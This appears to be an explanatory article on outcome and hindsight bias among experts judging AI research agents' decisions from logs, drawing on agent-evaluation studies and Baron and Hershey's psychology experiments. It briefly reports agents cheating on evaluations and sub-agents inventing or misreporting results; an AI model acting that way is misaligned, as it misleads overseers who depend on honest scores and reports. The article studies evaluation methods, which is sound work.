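# Outcome bias and hindsight when experts judge research decisions from AI agent logs

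## What reviewers of agent logs are asked to judge

An AI research agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter and a web browser. Given a research question, it reads papers, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes up the results. An agent log is the step-by-step record of this work. Evaluators have begun asking experts to read these logs and judge the agent's decisions, for example whether it picked a sensible experiment or gave up on an idea too soon.

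Experts who review agent logs often know how the run ended before they start reading. This creates a risk of two biases. In outcome bias, the outcome changes their rating of a decision by more than it reveals about that decision. In hindsight bias, they judge the outcome to have been more predictable because they already know it. Psychologists documented both biases in human judges decades before agent logs existed. How much they distort reviews of agent logs depends partly on what the expert is asked to rate.

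### The contents of a log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a log as having three parts. The first is everything the agent receives before it acts: the task instructions, the constraints, the tools and any system prompt. The second is the execution loop. At each step the model writes some reasoning and usually calls a tool, and the tool's output or error message feeds into the next step. The third is the final submission and its grading.

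Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because graders make mistakes too. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a narrower definition that covers the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, the tool calls and the tool outputs, but no score. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest choosing which logs to read partly by score, for instance by sampling from both the passes and the fails. This is sensible, but a reviewer who does it knows the outcome before reading the first decision. When human raters check an automated log scanner, Dubois and colleagues would ideally keep them blind to the scanner's labels and to what the researcher expects to find. That would not by itself hide whether the agent succeeded.

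Research logs are also very long. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, took apart one run by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7. The main agent made some 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, and the run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. The log also holds 57 messages from a human operator and eight context compactions, points where the software shortens the agent's working history to make room. (Compactions are awkward for anyone judging decisions. A reviewer who has read the whole log may remember findings that the agent no longer had in front of it.)

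### Decision points

A decision point is a place in the log where the agent chose between options. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a research decision as a recurring commitment that can be posed as a question about the current state of the research. The question must have a fixed type of answer and a defensible correct answer to score against. The paper lists 24 types of decision, including which action to take next, when to stop, and whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a direction.

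The hard part of judging a research decision is establishing a defensible correct answer. Zeng and colleagues generate the 2,000 cases in their benchmark from explicit rules that determine the right choice. When a model answered 60 cases from an earlier version without seeing the labels, it matched the rules in only 15, so either the model chose badly or the rules are open to dispute. Real logs come without such rules, so reviewers have to supply the standard themselves.

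The natural standard is decision quality, which is how good the choice was given what the agent knew, or could have found out, when it chose. The outcome often doesn't match the quality of the decision, because a sensible experiment can fail and a careless one can succeed by luck.

Decision points can also be hard to find, because the choices that set a project's direction may take up very little of the text. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied, a model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with one principal activity, and it labelled only two as hypothesising. The agent used roughly 22,000 tokens to come up with solutions and 7.8 million to review its own work. Pilditch and colleagues warn that using one label per output may well miss hypothesising that happens in passing.

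### Why evaluators read logs at all

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a score alone can misrepresent an agent's ability, fail to predict its performance in real use, and hide dangerous actions. Their example is the airline part of τ-Bench, a benchmark where agents handle customer service requests. They searched the logs for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. The AI judges that helped with this review saw the reference answer but not whether the submission had passed. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent would pass five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have used log review to catch agents cheating on evaluations, according to the center's *Analyzing Transcripts from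 AI Agent Evaluations*.

The case is stronger for research agents, because they can reach a correct answer through bad science. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. A model labeled steps in the logs with categories such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence and updating a belief. In 68% of the logs the agent gathered evidence and carried on without using it, and in 71% it never updated a belief. Task scores don't measure whether an agent uses its evidence or updates its beliefs. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date.

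Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluation exists to predict what the agent will do next time, and that one success is weak evidence that it would succeed again after a small change to the setup. They are replying to the objection that any success should count and that evaluators shouldn't dictate how an agent achieves it. Their argument is also a reason to care about decision quality, since an agent that succeeded by luck may not succeed again.

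Reviewers who read the log still see the outcome. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) represents outcome scoring as M(a, c\*), where an evaluator M compares the agent's answer a with the reference answer c\*. It represents process scoring as M(τ, a, c\*), which adds τ, the sequence of the agent's actions and observations, but keeps both answers.

### Choice, execution, reading, outcome

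A reviewer asked whether an experiment was "good" may be rating any of four things. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) separates them unusually well. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, each meant to show whether a direction deserved a larger study. For each experiment, the model that proposed it registered an event in advance, such as a difference above some threshold. A separate agent then tried to run every experiment, and AI auditors and reviewers assessed the results.

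| Object of the rating | Question for the reviewer | How the study measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The choice | Was this experiment worth running? | Auditors' rating of research value, 0 to 3 |
| The execution | Did the code test what the plan specified? | Auditors' verdict on faithfulness and validity |
| The reading of the result | What follows for the hypothesis? | Reviewers' verdict: for, against, mixed or uninformative |
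| The outcome | Did the registered event occur? | A rerun on a fresh machine |

In an agent log, the reading to assess is the agent's own: whether it drew the right conclusion from what it saw.

One group of experiments in the study shows why the outcome is a poor substitute for the other judgments. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The three reviewers agreed that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three of the agents had set their success threshold at 5 percentage points and cleared it. The fourth had set it at 8 and missed, so its experiment counted as a failure under its registered event, even though the evidence pointed the same way. The study does not fully separate the outcome from the other judgments, because the auditors who rated research value could see the rerun's output.

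*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) instead divides a run into solution framing, execution and feedback control, and computes all three from recorded scores. Part of the feedback-control score depends on how close the final result came to the best result of the run. Using recorded scores avoids subjective judgment, but it bases the rating of the process on outcomes.

### The shadow evaluation study

The best real case of people reading research logs for bad decisions is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by much of the team behind the log-analysis paper. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original authors without seeing their paper. One question was about controlling a language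 model's personality traits by changing its weights, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data starts to fail on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU credits and access to the open web. Authors from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular-data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

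The study team identified five failure modes in the logs: poor judgment about the bar for publishable research, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, ineffective backtracking from dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and drift away from instructions. Some of these are judgments about specific decisions. The tabular-data agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. The personality agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours evaluating three methods, but it saw some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues say that both agents rejected reasonable hypotheses on the basis of small datasets and tests too weak to detect a real effect reliably.

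Peter Kirgis and Andrew Schwartz led the log analysis, with contributions from seven other coauthors and some help from AI tools. None of the nine was among the authors who graded the papers. The team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports the rejections and then says the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs "to better understand these results". So the readers probably did most of their reading after the verdicts, knowing what they were. The paper does not record what each reader knew.

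None of this shows that the verdicts influenced the findings. The team had already seen agents explore too little in pilot runs that never went to the graders, although it thought poorly of those outputs too. Some findings are counts that would be the same whatever the grade, such as the agents spending less than half of their API budgets and exceeding a nine-page limit. Descriptions such as "poor judgment" and "uncreative" are more open to interpretation. Kirgis and colleagues write more generally that log analysis involves discretion and that they may have noticed failures more readily when these fitted their expectations.

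A grader can judge the reasoning separately from the outcome, as Viet Nguyen did when reviewing the tabular-data paper. Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work. But Nguyen called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no such signal could work, and gave the paper the lowest possible score.

Before sharing any results, the study's core team surveyed twelve coauthors about what they expected. The coauthors had full details of the agent's setup but not the research questions. Their median probability that the graders would give a weak accept or better was 30%, with individual answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Eleven of them also predicted what the logs would contain. Nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of unresolvable errors, but the agents got past every engineering obstacle except one bug in the surrounding software,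 which the team patched. Seven expected selective reporting, but the log readers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more compelling. The readers did find five cases of sub-agents inventing or misreporting results, all of which the main agent caught before the final draft. Other predictions were more accurate. Ten of the twelve coauthors expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and seven of the twelve named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure.

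Without those answers on file, it would be easy to say afterwards that everyone expected the rejections, when the median answer was only 30%.

### The pilot example

A real research project has only one ending, so an invented case is useful here. An agent tests a promising hypothesis on a small dataset (decision A), gets a null result, meaning no effect distinguishable from chance, and drops the hypothesis (decision B). Later, someone runs a much larger test, which proves the hypothesis right in one version of the case and wrong in the other. The logs of the two versions are identical up to and including decision B.

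A reviewer can say a good deal about decision B from the shared part of the log alone. Suppose the agent had reason to give the hypothesis even odds, and the small test would detect a true effect 30% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the hypothesis is true after a null result is

0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42.

The null result has barely changed the probability that the effect is real. Dropping a promising idea on that evidence looks like a mistake, unless the agent had something clearly better to do. If the test would have detected a true effect 90% of the time, the same null result lowers the probability to about 0.10, and dropping the idea looks reasonable. Neither figure depends on the later test. The reviewer can also check whether the agent looked for other explanations. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026)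 points out that a negative result might mean that the method is flawed or the evaluation setup is wrong. It might also be an interesting finding in its own right.

Decision A needs its own rating. A quick first look can be a good choice even if it cannot settle the question, as long as the agent does not then treat it as settled.

Experts might call decision B a blunder if they know that the hypothesis was right, and efficient if they know that it was wrong. Ratings of A or B could reasonably differ between the two versions if the larger test drew attention to something the agent could have noticed when it chose, such as a defect in the small dataset. If there was nothing of that kind to notice, the agent was in exactly the same position in both versions, and a different rating seems hard to justify.

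## The Baron–Hershey experiments on judging decisions by results

In the pilot example, the agent is in the same position at decision B whether the hypothesis later proves right or wrong. Baron and Hershey (1988) set up the same situation with human decision makers in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They described a decision to students, along with everything the decision maker knew and how the decision turned out. In all five experiments, students judged the decision or the decision maker more favorably when the outcome was good.

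### Removing the good reasons to use an outcome

Baron and Hershey divide the facts about a decision according to who has them. Joint information is what both the decision maker and the judge know. Judge information is what only the judge knows, which here is the outcome. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew. It can make the outcome relevant, because a bad result may mean that the decision maker ignored a risk the judge can't see. The experiments leave no actor information, because the judge gets the possible results and their probabilities, which are understood to be everything relevant that the decision maker knew. The judge also gets the outcome, and if ratings still depend on it, Baron and Hershey count the difference as outcome bias.

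Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities partly to keep out hindsight bias. They wanted to know whether a bad result would lower the rating even when the stated risk stayed the same. They point out that outside the laboratory, outcome bias and hindsight bias could together distort ratings more than either would alone.

The results of earlier studies had possible explanations other than outcome bias. One study found that people hold a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage is worse, but the participants may have been judging how much to punish the driver. In another, nurses judged a colleague who had left a bed rail down, and their judgments depended on whether the patient fell. The nurses might reasonably have taken a fall as evidence that the patient had been restless or confused, and that the colleague should have noticed.

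### Experiment 1: medical decisions

In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but "8% of the people who have this operation die from the operation itself". His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

Twenty students rated the decisions in 15 such cases from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. The instructions reminded students to evaluate the quality of the thinking behind the decision. Every student saw both versions of each case, placed as far apart in the questionnaire as possible.

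| Decision | Decision maker | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart surgery | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery | Physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery | Patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Ordering a worthless test | Physician | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Choosing test 1 over test 2 (result: disease A) | Physician | −0.07 | −1.30 |
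| Choosing test 1 over test 2 (result: disease B) | Physician | −0.22 | −1.35 |

Success raised ratings by 0.70 points on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so showing everyone both versions probably made the effect smaller.

The largest gaps are in the choice between two tests, where there is a correct answer to compare with. Diseases A and B are equally likely. Surgery always cures A, while treatment for B works a third of the time. Test 1 identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B, and test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. The chance of a cure is

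test 1: 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 1/3 ≈ 0.593

test 2: 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 1/3 ≈ 0.593

The tests are equally good, so the right rating for choosing test 1 is 0. Students rated the choice close to 0 when the operation worked and well below 0 when it failed. Baron and Hershey had no group of students who saw no outcome, so they couldn't tell whether only failures distort ratings. Because test 2 looks better at a glance, such a group might have rated the choice of test 1 below 0 anyway, which would mean that success raised the ratings.

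### Experiment 2: does the outcome make some arguments stand out?

Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons why an outcome might sway people who already know the odds. People may overextend the usually reliable rule that bad results come from bad decisions. They may treat luck as a personal trait. Or the outcome may change which arguments stand out (the salience explanation). After a patient dies in surgery, for example, the risk of death stands out as an argument against operating, even when the person judging the decision tries to set the death aside.

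Experiment 2 tested salience. Forty-one students rated decisions on a wider scale, from −30 to 30, and then rated the importance of various arguments from 0 (irrelevant) to 30 (decisive). One argument was that the operation might cause death, which would be worse than living ten more years without surgery. For each decision, Baron and Hershey added up the importance ratings of the arguments in its favor and subtracted those of the arguments against it. If salience explains outcome bias, this balance should be more favorable after a success than after a failure.

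Success raised the ratings by 4.97 points for surgery chosen by a physician, 4.15 points for surgery chosen by a patient, and 3.50 points for decisions about a cancer test. The balance of arguments changed with the outcome only for surgery chosen by a physician, as did students' ratings of how desirable the possible results were, such as ten more years with pain. Baron and Hershey say they cannot explain why the other decisions differed. Salience can explain at most part of the outcome bias, since the bias also appeared where the measured arguments did not change.

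The cancer test also puts the size of outcome bias in perspective. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers and has a 20% false alarm rate. After a positive X-ray, the probability of cancer would be

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.17.

This is still below 20%, so the X-ray can't change the treatment and isn't worth its cost and risk. Students nonetheless rated ordering it above skipping it. They gave the physician who ordered it 16.8 when there turned out to be no cancer and 11.2 when there was, while the physician who correctly skipped it got −1.0 and −9.3 in the same two cases. The outcome moved these ratings by roughly 6 to 8 points and students' misjudgment of the test moved them by about 18 to 20, so hiding the outcome would have left the larger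 error in place.

### Experiment 3: gambles and the option not taken

Students may have suspected that these medical cases left something out, since real medical decisions are rarely so simple. In Experiment 3, Baron and Hershey used gambles instead, and told 40 students to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined every chance event and that the decision maker knew no more than the students did.

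In one set of cases, a man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. When he took the gamble, students rated the decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. Across the four pairs of this kind, winning raised the rating by 9.91 points.

The gambles also let students see what the other choice would have paid. When the man took the safe $200, students rated him 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300, though he got $200 either way. These foregone outcomes changed ratings by 5.03 points on average, about half the effect of actual outcomes. The test of salience again gave mixed results, since the balance of arguments shifted with actual outcomes but not reliably with foregone ones.

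Foregone outcomes matter for research agents because many of their decisions are to stop. In the pilot example, the larger test shows what would have happened if the agent had kept pursuing the hypothesis it dropped. Usually nobody finds this out, but a reviewer who has worked on the same question, as the graders in the shadow evaluation study had, may know where the abandoned direction leads.

### Experiment 4: people who say outcomes shouldn't count

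After Experiment 1, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still showed outcome bias as a group. Four of the eight said they had not been influenced by it, but all four had rated successes higher than failures, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Baron and Hershey tested this more systematically in Experiment 4, with 29 students. They used a student's ratings of decisions only if the student said afterwards that outcomes should not affect such ratings. Success still raised these ratings, by 2.90 points on the scale from −30 to 30. Students rated the decision with the better outcome higher in 31.0% of pairs and lower in 12.6%. Many of those who said outcomes shouldn't have influenced them also thought that outcomes had. Most of them said they hadn't thought much about the role of outcomes until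 the questions at the end.

The students also predicted each physician's future competence as a decision maker, from 0 (the least competent physician in the US) to 100 (the most competent). They were asked to imagine that patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. Among the 25 who said that outcomes shouldn't count here either, a good outcome raised predicted competence by 3.41 points. The effect was small, and the two predictions were the same in 62% of pairs. But it means that one lucky result can change predictions about future decisions as well as judgments of past ones, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of evaluating an agent is to predict what it will do next.

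Baron and Hershey told participants in this experiment that the physician who made the decision never carried out the procedure. In an earlier pilot without that statement, students gave surgical skill as a reason for counting the outcome. This was sensible, since a death may well be evidence about the surgeon's skill. An AI agent often both chooses an experiment and writes the code for it, so a failed run can be fair evidence about execution but weak evidence about the choice.

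Some students openly defended using outcomes to judge decisions. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", apparently treating luck as a lasting trait of the physician.

### Experiment 5: when the loser chose better

In the first four experiments, students saw cases that were identical except for the outcome, which might have suggested that the outcome was supposed to matter. Baron and Hershey also anticipated the objection that students had little information besides the outcome. Experiment 5 deals with both problems. It used 111 students from Baron's class on thinking and decision making, none of whom saw matched cases.

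Each participant imagined being in an experiment where another student chooses a deck of cards for both of them. A red card wins each of them $20, and a black card wins nothing. The ordinary deck has 26 red and 26 black cards, and the mystery deck has an unknown mix. The other student picks one deck for the first draw and switches decks for the second, and either wins both times or loses both times. Before and after learning this, participants said whether they would let the other student make two more choices for them, at prices ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5.

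When the mystery deck comes first, both players then switch to the ordinary deck, but only the loser is right to switch. If every mix of red and black is equally likely at the start, drawing a red card raises the chance that the next card from the mystery deck is red to about two-thirds, and drawing a black card lowers it to about one-third. The chance with the ordinary deck is one-half, so the winner should stay with the mystery deck and the loser should switch.

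| First deck and results | More willing to let the player decide | Less willing | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mystery deck, two wins | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck, two losses | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck, two wins | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck, two losses | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Participants trusted the winner more and the loser less, even in the condition where the loser had chosen better. Most participants in the table didn't change their minds, so the effect comes from a minority, nearly all of whom shifted in the same direction.

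In their written reasons, only one person who showed the bias gave the outcome as a justification. Many criticized the player for choosing a deck about which nothing was known, and this criticism was especially common after losses. The criticism is reasonable and doesn't mention the result, but people who saw the player win could have made it too. If a reviewer of an agent log justifies a low rating with facts the agent had at the time, the outcome may still have influenced which facts the reviewer picked.

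### Later tests of the heart surgery case

Twenty students are too few to give a precise estimate of the effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people recruited online. They registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, and each participant saw only one version. The average rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure when a physician made the decision, and 1.76 and 0.90 when the patient made it. The gaps were 1.10 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

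In the physician's version, some participants raised a separate objection, that the patient should have made the decision. That criticism is fair whatever the outcome, yet 29 people raised ethical concerns of this kind after the operation failed and 16 after it succeeded, in groups of nearly equal size. This again looks like an effect of salience, although the researchers didn't set out to test it here.

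Two other teams have used the same case. Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, gave it to students in Spain, some in Spanish and some in English, and found about the same bias in both languages. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included it in a long survey of 2,058 US adults but made the successful operation riskier than the failed one. People still rated the decision that ended badly lower, and they did so again when they answered the question about a month later.

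| Study (physician decides) | Participants | After success | After failure | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baron and Hershey, Experiment 1 | 20 students, both versions each | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 adults, one version each | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Vives and colleagues, in Spanish | 346 students, one version each | 5.54 | 5.12 | about 0.4 |

Vives and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7, and the other studies used a scale from −3 to 3. The d for the 1988 study comes from people who rated both versions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

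The effect has the same direction every time, but its size varies a lot. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that theirs may be so large because participants had to answer comprehension questions correctly before rating the decision, including one about whether the operation had been successful. That question may have made them think more about the outcome, or hinted that they were supposed to use it. For this case, an estimate of about half a standard deviation seems safer than 1.10.

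None of these studies asked anyone to rate the decision without an outcome, so they can't show whether success inflates ratings or failure deflates them. Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019) included that comparison in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*. They asked 46 parents to rate four decisions in which other parents had gone against expert advice about a child, each presented with a good outcome, with a bad outcome and with no outcome. For some decisions, the good outcome moved ratings further from the no-outcome rating than the bad outcome did. Reviewers may therefore be too generous to lucky agents as well as too harsh on unlucky ones.

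The bias was weakest for the decision not to vaccinate a child, and Damnjanović and colleagues connect this with how much the decision matters to parents. It may also be weak because the ratings had little room to fall. Parents gave that decision 1.76 out of 7 after a good outcome and 1.26 after a bad one, both close to the bottom of the scale.

### Objections to calling it a bias

In everyday speech, a "bad decision" is often just one that ended badly. If students understood the question that way, they were reporting the result and made no mistake. Experiment 4 answers this objection well for the 1988 studies, because its participants said that outcomes were irrelevant to the question and were influenced by them anyway.

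The objection applies more strongly to the replication. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average in every group was above 4. Most of Baron and Hershey's students had said they shouldn't. So part of the large effect in the 2023 replication may come from people who saw nothing wrong with judging a decision by its result. Only 44 participants, about 6%, said they definitely or probably shouldn't use the outcome. They too rated the successful decision higher (1.71 against 0.96, d = 0.64), although with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

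What people say about the importance of outcomes may also be partly an excuse for their ratings. Participants answered this question after giving their rating, and those who had read about a success gave outcomes slightly more importance than those who had read about a failure. The importance they gave to outcomes did not explain the size of the effect.

Vives and colleagues tested the same case in both designs and found a gap of 0.37 to 0.48 points when students saw both versions and 0.42 to 0.54 when they saw only one. These similar results are evidence against the worry that matched cases create the bias by hinting that outcomes are relevant.

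A harder possibility to rule out is that judges don't believe what they are told. Someone who reads that a patient died may suspect that the physician had seen warning signs, whatever the instructions say. Baron and Hershey accept that this may have happened in their experiments, but reply that it would still be a bias if the judge had no good reason for the suspicion. This is fair, but unfounded suspicion would be a different mistake from the one they set out to find, and it would need a different remedy, such as better evidence of what the decision maker knew.

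Outcome bias also appeared in the cases involving a roulette wheel and decks of cards, where participants had little reason for suspicion. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, provide stronger evidence from an experiment where some participants judged the efforts of others. The judges could observe effort perfectly, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's account of it, but luck still biased their judgments. The bias persisted when independent third parties did the judging. Disbelief may contribute to outcome bias in the medical cases, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation.

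### From short cases to agent logs

Asking people to rate the quality of a decision doesn't eliminate the outcome's influence on their ratings, and this is the finding most likely to apply to experts reviewing agent logs. Evaluators should still define decision quality, since the replication suggests that many people will otherwise count the result and think they are right to do so. But people who accept the definition can still give biased ratings without realizing it, so a reviewer's assurance that the result made no difference is weak evidence.

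The size of the effect in these experiments can't be carried over to reviews of agent logs. In the heart surgery case, the outcome is one of perhaps half a dozen facts, and it comes last. An agent log may run to millions of tokens, so a reviewer who has followed the agent's reasoning closely has far more to base a rating on, which could dilute the outcome's influence. A long log could also strengthen the bias, because it gives a reviewer who knows the run failed many small flaws to notice. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Baron and Hershey also chose the 8% risk because pilot data suggested it would make the decision look difficult, and outcomes may have less influence when a choice is clearly good or clearly foolish.

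The students were given the exact odds, but reviewers of research decisions almost never know, for example, that an experiment had a 92% chance of working. They must estimate the odds, usually after seeing the result, so hindsight bias can affect their estimates. The result may also be valid evidence of what the agent could have known. A gap between ratings of successful and failed runs therefore doesn't measure bias in the way it did in the 1988 experiments.

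Each case in these studies also has only one decision and one outcome that follows directly from it, whereas a research run has dozens of decisions or more and perhaps one final score. Knowing the score might slightly lower a reviewer's ratings of every decision in a failed run, or it might lead the reviewer to blame one decision for the failure and judge the others leniently. The average rating could be the same either way, but the second effect would do more damage to a review meant to identify the bad decisions.

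Finally, the participants were students, parents and members of the public, with no special knowledge of the decisions they judged. This can matter a lot. In the cancer test case, students misjudged the value of the X-ray whatever the outcome, a mistake an expert would be less likely to make. Only studies of experts can show whether expertise also protects against outcome bias.

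## Medical experts reviewing cases with known results

Doctors often review each other's decisions after a patient has come to harm, whether in hospital meetings, for insurers or as expert witnesses. They usually know what happened to the patient. Several research teams have tested how much this knowledge matters by giving doctors the same case with different endings. Most found that the ending had a large effect on the doctors' ratings, but a survey in Iowa found almost none.

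### Twenty-one anesthetic injuries

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked whether anesthesiologists judge care more harshly when the resulting injury is permanent than when it is temporary. They started with 21 real cases of injury under anesthesia. According to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper's report on a talk by Cheney, the cases came from a project that analyzes closed malpractice claims.

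The cases were standardized abstracts covering eight kinds of anesthetic complication. For each case, Caplan and colleagues wrote a second version that differed only in the severity of the injury, replacing a temporary injury with a plausible permanent one or a permanent injury with a temporary one. They split the 42 abstracts at random into two sets, so that each reviewer saw only one version of a case. The 112 reviewers were practicing anesthesiologists who didn't know the purpose of the study.

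Reviewers rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge. They had no set criteria and relied on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers were significantly harsher on the version with the permanent injury.

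Worse care probably causes more permanent injuries, so even fair reviewers would give lower ratings to real cases that ended in one. In this study, however, the researchers changed the outcomes in both directions, and reviewers rated the same care lower when the case described a permanent injury, whether or not that was the real outcome.

Hugh and Dekker, in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, point out that a severe outcome also made the reviewers more willing to judge the care at all, so fewer of them chose "impossible to judge". The three shares must add up to 100%, so if "appropriate" and "impossible to judge" both fell, "less than appropriate" must have risen by more than "appropriate" fell. A permanent injury therefore seems to have made reviewers more confident as well as harsher, although it gave them no more information about what the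 anesthesiologist had done.

Both versions of every case ended badly, so the study varied the severity of the harm and did not compare failure with success. It also had no group that rated the care without knowing the injury. Severity could sometimes be fair evidence about the care. For example, a permanent brain injury might suggest that the patient went without oxygen for longer than the abstract indicated. The reviewers may therefore have been guessing at actor information, a possibility that Baron and Hershey could largely rule out by using a roulette wheel. Such guesses seem unlikely to explain a shift of about 30 points, but the design can't exclude that.

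Cheney's talk also covered a related study in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same claim files. Their agreement about whether the care was appropriate was fair to good overall and for permanent injuries, but only slight for temporary ones. Cooper notes that the higher agreement for permanent injuries could simply reflect reviewers' greater tendency to judge care inappropriate after such injuries. Raters who agree are therefore not necessarily accurate. If all the reviewers of an agent log know that the run failed, they may agree because they share a bias.

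### The Iowa malpractice survey

Arthur Hartz and colleagues at the University of Iowa wanted to know whether a poll of ordinary doctors could give courts better information than hired expert witnesses. According to Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases*, they wrote one-page summaries of three closed malpractice cases and one active case, in which a doctor had missed a diagnosis or failed to refer the patient to a specialist. They also wrote three variations on two of the closed cases, for a total of seven versions. They sent each version, with key quotes from the medical experts on both sides, to a separate group of randomly selected doctors. Replies came from 219 of 350 family physicians and 110 of 216 specialists practicing in the community.

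The survey asked whether the patient should have seen a specialist for further evaluation. In the three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the family physicians said they would have made a different referral decision from the defendant's. These percentages changed little when the researchers altered the patient's outcome, but a lot when they altered the symptoms and findings the patient came in with.

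Relias Media illustrates the result with two of the cases. One patient had unusual symptoms and died of a heart attack, and most doctors thought the defendant had acted adequately. Another survived a late diagnosis of appendicitis, and 80% of doctors thought the diagnostic care was inadequate. So doctors don't automatically condemn care that ends in a death. But these were different patients who received different care, so comparing them can't show how much the outcome affected the doctors' judgments.

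### Why the two studies disagree

One difference is that Caplan and colleagues asked doctors to judge a colleague, while the Iowa survey asked them about the referral decision itself. Doctors may have fairly settled habits about when to refer a patient, and may answer from those habits however the case turned out.

This can't easily be the whole explanation, because the Iowa doctors seem to have rated the care too. In *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care*, Graber, Hartz and colleagues (2005) say that the outcome affected those ratings much less than the defendant's management of the case did. But the outcome could still have had a large effect if management had a much larger one. Caplan and colleagues kept the care the same in both versions, so their study can't show whether a change in the care would have moved ratings by more than 30 points, though it may well have.

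The material also differed in that the Iowa doctors read quotes arguing both sides of the dispute. If outcomes influence people partly by making some arguments stand out, as Baron and Hershey suggested, presenting both sides may weaken the effect. The quotes would also have made clear that the case had led to a legal dispute, so even doctors who read the milder ending would have known that something had gone wrong.

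Finally, the Iowa survey was a much weaker test of the outcome's effect. It had three altered cases, some of them with altered symptoms, while Caplan and colleagues had 21 matched pairs. If the seven groups were about equal in size, roughly 31 family physicians answered for each case. The margin of error for a difference between two such groups, when opinion is evenly divided, is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 31) ≈ 0.25,

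or 25 percentage points. Adding the specialists brings it down to about 20. The survey could easily have missed an effect of 15 or 20 points in a single case.

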